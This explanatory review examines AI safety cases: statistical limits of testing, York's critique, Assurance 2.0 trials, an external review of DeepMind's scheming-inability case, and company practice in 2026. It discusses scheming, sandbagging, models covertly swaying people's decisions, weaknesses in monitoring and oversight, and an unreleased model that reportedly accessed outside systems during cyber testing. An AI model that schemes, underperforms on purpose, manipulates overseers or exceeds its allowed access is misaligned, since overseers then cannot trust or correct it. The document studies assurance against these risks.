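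Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the other report for ONR, applies the whole-system view to nuclear sites. It analyses the "AI-modulated system", which includes the operators, the data, the training process and the organisation as well as the software. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. A nuclear operator might still justify using one if the rest of the system can tolerate its errors, or catch and recover from them, and if the benefits outweigh the remaining risk under the ALARP principle.

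Adelard does not think that adding a human supervisor is enough to make a system safe. The supervisor has to notice the error and have time to reach a safe state, and organisations often use the supervisor as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for problems they could not easily have spotted. The route map proposes that the industry begin with uses such as predicting when parts need maintenance, and try out its methods on systems with limited control before moving to fully autonomous ones.

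### How much testing would be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby say that black-box tests, including red-teaming, give "very low confidence". High confidence in a low failure rate requires many tests. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5 per cent. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, the number of trials the system must complete without a failure.

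| Claim to establish | Failure rate p | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle's cut-out | 1 in 1,000 dry boils | 3,000 dry boils |
| Practical limit for testing software | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| A critical aircraft system | 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion hours |
| GovAI's sample objective for frontier AI | 10^-7 per year | 30 million system-years |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. The last row understates the problem because the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues covers everything the deployed system might cause, so a million copies running for a year arguably count as one system-year rather than a million. The trials would also have to include realistic attackers, who look for the inputs that make a system fail.

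Aircraft makers reach a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by combining tests with conservative design and knowledge of how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design when available. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Nobody understands a trained model in comparable detail, so its safety case has to rely mostly on tests.

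Adelard explains why tests are weak evidence that an AI system is safe. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as the highest temperature a controller accepts, because they understand the program well enough to predict what happens in between. An AI system can fail far from any boundary. If developers split one dataset into training and test sets, the tests will also miss any flaw that both sets share. Adelard adds that large-scale testing is impractical because people usually have to judge the answers, but this does not apply to the cyber template, because a computer can mark its exercises.

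The 3/p rule also matters more for some AI safety cases than for others. It concerns how often a system fails, which a developer needs to know when arguing from control or trustworthiness. An inability argument concerns whether the model can do something at all, so it does not require estimating a failure rate. If a model fails 100 out of 100 easy exercises, that is decent evidence that it would fail harder ones. This argument is similar in form to the one about fissile material, but engineers can measure how much uranium a core holds, while a model's low score may only mean that the evaluators wrote poor prompts.

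### Arguments written after the fact

The most direct criticism of the AI literature comes from the University of York, where GSN originated. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is relevant only if the researchers also adopt the techniques behind it. Otherwise, Feakins and colleagues argue, there is no reason to borrow the method, and developers should find another name for presenting evidence at release.

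Safety engineers' main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is scrapped, so that it can influence the design. The AI versions mostly take a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made many decisions during development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing an engine against bird strikes is one step among many. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include removing weapons-related material from the training data, or considering beforehand the risks of a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

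The AI papers do discuss this. Buhl and colleagues note that some industries produce a safety case before they develop the system, and suggest that an AI company's development team could use one throughout its work to decide what further safeguards to add. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the passage but find it brief. AISI described its own work as sketches. Goemans and colleagues called their template a proof of concept and said that decisions before deployment also matter.

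These replies answer the charge of ignorance better than they answer the underlying objection, since none of the papers works through a safety case that changes how a developer builds a model. The cyber template could hardly do so, because if the model scores too high, the inability argument fails and the template contains no advice on what to change.

### The notation charge

Feakins and colleagues also say the cyber template misuses its notation. For example, they object that C2.2, the claim about novel cyberattacks, rests directly on evidence of the developer's plans for monitoring and withdrawal, with no argument in between.

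CAE has no rule against linking a claim directly to evidence. Adelard's guide to the notation calls the argument element "optional" and permits a direct link where the support is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Adelard's evidence-incorporation block exists to attach a claim to a record. The York group's GSN example also ends in goals that rest directly on evidence.

But the block suits only a claim that the record can establish by itself, and C2.2 is much broader. A procedure for withdrawing the model shows only that the company has a plan. To conclude that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk, the developer would also have to claim that its monitoring will detect them, that it will withdraw the model, and that it can do both before serious harm occurs. The two defeaters that Goemans and colleagues record here are objections to these unstated claims. Feakins and colleagues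 therefore found a real gap in the reasoning, but adding a box labelled "argument" would not fill it. The gap is also a poor basis for a general criticism, because the template does put arguments between its claims at all the other levels they pass through.

### What York proposes instead

Feakins and colleagues would base the safety case on ordinary risk management. The developer identifies hazards, eliminates those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. It tracks the hazards in a hazard log, and a named "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it.

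In their short example, the hazard is that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept that the human feedback also makes the model flatter its users more. Both remedies are further training of the model, so Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably object again that the model is being relied on to guard against itself.

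The proposal handles the largest risks poorly. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and they turn to ALARP to resolve this. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk is too high, so under ALARP the risk owner can never stop reducing it. ALARP does not supply a finite value for the catastrophe or a separate limit on its probability, so someone has to set one or the other.

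Their larger example is a GSN diagram. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath that claim are two "hazardous events": weapons capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence under each. The cyber template leaves out development.

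It also repeats the template's worst omission, the lack of a hazard analysis. Feakins and colleagues say that their two events are among many, so controlling both would not establish the top-level claim, but they do no analysis to find the others. Their evidence comes from published research on various models and methods, so the diagram is not a safety case for any actual system. They also use their terms inconsistently. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and by those definitions a weapons capability is a hazard rather than a hazardous event.

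Habli and six colleagues had already published a fuller York proposal, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, in 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument treats safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument combines the social and technical sides, placing claims about an AI component within a case for the whole system. A grounded argument keeps to established safety practice. The scheme covers both narrow and general-purpose AI. It gives developers a place for each claim, but they still lack evidence for claims about how a general-purpose model will behave in unforeseen settings. Feakins and colleagues mention the scheme as something later work could build on, but they do not apply it in their diagram.

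### Where the engineers disagree

Safety engineers give AI developers inconsistent advice. Feakins and colleagues think the term "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, since safety and security have historically been separate domains. Bloomfield and Rushby want to integrate the two, and they approvingly quote the British government slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". Their view fits frontier AI better, because when a criminal gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital, the security breach causes the harm.

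They also differ over whether someone should write down the opposing argument. Clymer's group had recommended that regulators read a risk case by outside experts alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend more use of counter-cases to combat confirmation bias and to set out the views of people who weigh the risks differently.

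Haddon-Cave proposed the risk case as a new form of the operator's own document, meant to keep the operator's attention on danger. A counter-case, such as the risk case Clymer's group proposed, is a second document that argues for the opposite conclusion. Feakins and colleagues do not say why the ministry rejected risk cases. Its decision is weak evidence against counter-cases unless its reasons also apply to a second argument by independent experts.

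## Reviews of AI safety cases and their use by companies, 2025 to 2026

Adelard's current method, Assurance 2.0, has had at least two trials on AI safety cases, both led by Stephen Barrett of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. In the first, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the cyber template's top-level claim is either true or false, while an executive deciding on a release wants to know how likely it is to be true. They used Assurance 2.0 to try to estimate that probability.

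### Putting a number on confidence

They expanded a small part of the branch on novel attacks, the claim that the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within five more days, and that the company switches the model off within a day after that. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a side-claim, and the step that combines them also needs a side-claim, so seven points are open to doubt.

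Assurance 2.0 has two ways of combining these doubts. The product method multiplies the confidences, so seven components at confidence p give p^7. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 1 − 7(1 − p). For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, both methods require about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues also tried 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the three smaller claims, with some further doubt about the side-claims. The product method then gave 20 per cent confidence, and the sum-of-doubts method gave a value below zero.

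By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would need 99.95 per cent confidence in each. It is hard to imagine having that much confidence in a claim that executives will withdraw a profitable product within a day.

The low totals partly reflect the methods. The product method assumes that the components fail independently, though one budget cut could weaken all three activities. The sum of doubts doesn't assume independence, contrary to what Barrett and colleagues write, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however they are related. Both methods also lower an argument's score when an engineer improves it by replacing one vague step with five explicit ones. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a manual correction for this, which reintroduces the personal judgement that the numbers were meant to limit.

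To get its probabilities, the group adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. For experts, it used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 professional roles. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were more accurate than the site's own forecasts. The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters would prove justified. Its estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent for seven of them and 19 per cent for the eighth, that a scheming model might resist the extra training meant to bring out its abilities.

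Ten repetitions produced nearly the same figures. But 50 copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy. The narrow range of the figures also suggests that the panel hardly distinguished between seven quite different doubts.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even when the figures are not credible. Their most useful finding, which involved no figures, concerned unforeseeable attacks. The template relies on monitoring to detect these attacks, but monitoring may miss some, and Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess any risk that remains. The developer cannot assess the risk of an attack that nobody has imagined, so the argument returns to the problem that monitoring was supposed to solve.

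### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), including Bloomfield, reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

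DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled people. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can put to use. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.
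2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The logic is valid, and if the tests of one ability turn out to be faulty, the tests of the other can still support the conclusion. The reviewers nevertheless listed the "or" in the second step as a breach of CAE and wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, because either alone might be enough for severe harm. That reason is an objection to the first step, and if it is right, DeepMind does need to rule out both abilities.

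The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, admitting doubts and releasing its tests. They first had difficulty working out what the case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it informed a release, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. The case also did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had said in another paper that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

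DeepMind did not describe the system it was assuring either. A model in use comes with instructions, memory, tools, monitors and people who can stop it. The reviewers represented such a system as eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. A model that seems unaware of its surroundings in a short test might learn about them later from documents or stored notes. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

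DeepMind had recorded many of the defeaters itself. For example, a model might act too fast for its overseers, or the company might weaken oversight to save money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, such a case is unfinished. The case also depends on oversight, so it is partly a control argument as well as an inability argument. The reviewers noticed this on first reading but did not develop it.

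### Severe harm without stealth

To test the first step, the reviewers looked for cases in which people had done great damage under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In each case, the usual controls failed to stop a single change from reaching an important system, and no exceptional stealth was required.

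These examples are strong evidence against DeepMind's premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and against its top-level claim, which is worded to cover every kind of harm. They are weaker evidence against the narrower argument about scheming, because both were accidents. Unlike an engineer who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur has something to hide, though they may be able to pass off the damage as a mistake. Knight Capital's loss was also well below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example, because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid bets that cost it billions.

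The reviewers then did some of the hazard analysis that earlier AI safety cases had lacked. They described two kinds of route to harm. In one, today's model weakens the safeguards that will have to restrain its successor, either deliberately or because staff rely on it so heavily that they stop understanding their systems. In the other, a model causes the harm directly, through its own misaligned action or because human error has left it in an unsafe position. Some of these routes need little stealth, and some need no misalignment. But the reviewers found the routes by brainstorming, so they have no better grounds than DeepMind for thinking their list is complete.

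### What the tests supported

The reviewers graded how well DeepMind's test results supported its claims. For both situational awareness and stealth, the results moderately confirmed the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour being tested. They only weakly confirmed the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks the ability in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, and a model could fail them because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

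The reviewers considered quantifying this with confirmation measures but published no numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". The group's 2025 attempt at quantification ended similarly, and quantification has so far been the least useful part of Assurance 2.0 for AI.

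Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases. None tries to prove that the model is dangerous. Each argues that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion.

- **The tests:** poor results cannot establish that an ability is absent. The model might have been sandbagging, the tests covered too little, and behaviour on a few tasks reveals little about what a model could do with other tools or more context.
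- **Human oversight:** DeepMind never specifies who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut it down. A model also differs from an employee. It works faster, many copies may share the same fault, and it can produce more than anyone can check. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without detection.
- **Testing only the product:** good scores for one version say little about the next unless the company controls changes, protects its testing software from tampering, gives someone the authority to stop a release and employs competent safety staff.

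The second objection is the most damaging, because the comparison with human employees depends on oversight and DeepMind concedes much of the objection in its own defeaters. Part of the reviewers' first objection is that DeepMind offers no proof that the model was not sandbagging, but perhaps no developer could supply such proof.

### How much weight the review can bear

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard needed for a deployment decision, though they acknowledge that it may have been meant as research. The lack of a hazard log or a table of remaining risks is not a serious fault in an exploratory paper. An undefined top-level claim is a problem for either purpose, because nobody can tell what would refute it. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field and do not single out DeepMind.

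One of the inventors of Assurance 2.0 helped to write the review, so it isn't a neutral test of the method either. The team noticed many of the problems when they first read the case, before any structured analysis, and the members with more relevant experience found more of them. The team had studied CAE the week before, so the method may have helped even then. We can't tell how much it helped without a second, equally experienced team working in its own way.

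DeepMind meant its case to cover immediate successors to the model within four months, but the review took three months of part-time work and appeared almost a year after the case. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing system description before doing anything else.

### What companies do in late 2026

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of a safety case while a model is still in training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, company leaders could accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw their decisions. In August 2026, an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its rules, according to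 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. A colleague looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The board's safety committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. On 18 November,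 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

The September guidelines partly address the York group's complaint that AI safety cases start too late, because a weak case can now stop a training run while the developer can still change the model. The dissent report is close to a counter-case, but its author and the people with vetoes work for OpenAI, whereas Clymer's group wanted outside experts to write the opposing case.

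Outsiders still see little of this. The guidelines include a promise to report serious incidents of misalignment publicly, which is less than a promise to publish the safety cases themselves. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company's risk assessments cover publicly released models and some used only internally. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control.

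Google DeepMind has been more open about its argument but less clear about how the argument is used. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, allows an external release only after the company has compared the model with its capability limits and found the result acceptable. Barrett's team could study the scheming case because DeepMind had published it, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had based any decision on it.

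METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed risk reports published by Anthropic. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and in March 2026 it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest precedent for their own, and say they had only limited engagement with the developer they were reviewing.

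OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument for the cyber risk of its strongest models. Coulton, in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (December 2025), reported that the company was already assuming that new models could pose a high risk. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The cyber template's test was whether a model could raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice. Astra is far beyond that, so its safety case has to rest on safeguards. The same is true for any developer with a comparable model, though the template could still be used for weaker models.

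### Whether a strong case is possible in time

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that if a company built AI that surpassed top human experts within four years, the chance that companies would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases was below 20 per cent. By "high-assurance" he meant something like showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is under 0.25 per cent.

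One reason was security, since the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments. The other was scheming. Greenblatt thought that even very favourable evidence might only reduce its probability to about 3 per cent. Reaching 0.25 per cent would require further evidence strong enough to cut the risk by a factor of twelve, and he saw no likely source for it. He also worried that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that their model is safe, and he preferred reports that simply assess the risk.

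Supporters of safety cases share some of Greenblatt's doubts. Joshua Clymer, whose group set out the four kinds of argument, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and says the work has improved his own understanding of how to reduce risks. He believes that developers with a couple of years for careful research could become more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system was safe, but a 10 per cent doubt is forty times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years and, like Greenblatt, prefers risk reports for the near term. Buhl and colleagues think companies can already write rudimentary safety cases, but expect that cases for future systems will need significant research breakthroughs.

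Greenblatt also predicted that a company unable to make such a case would continue anyway, because a pause might have to last many years and would ruin its competitive position. He thought a comparatively responsible company would often be right to continue. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a leading company will stop at least some work for safety reasons, though halting one training run is a far smaller sacrifice than the years-long pause Greenblatt had in mind.
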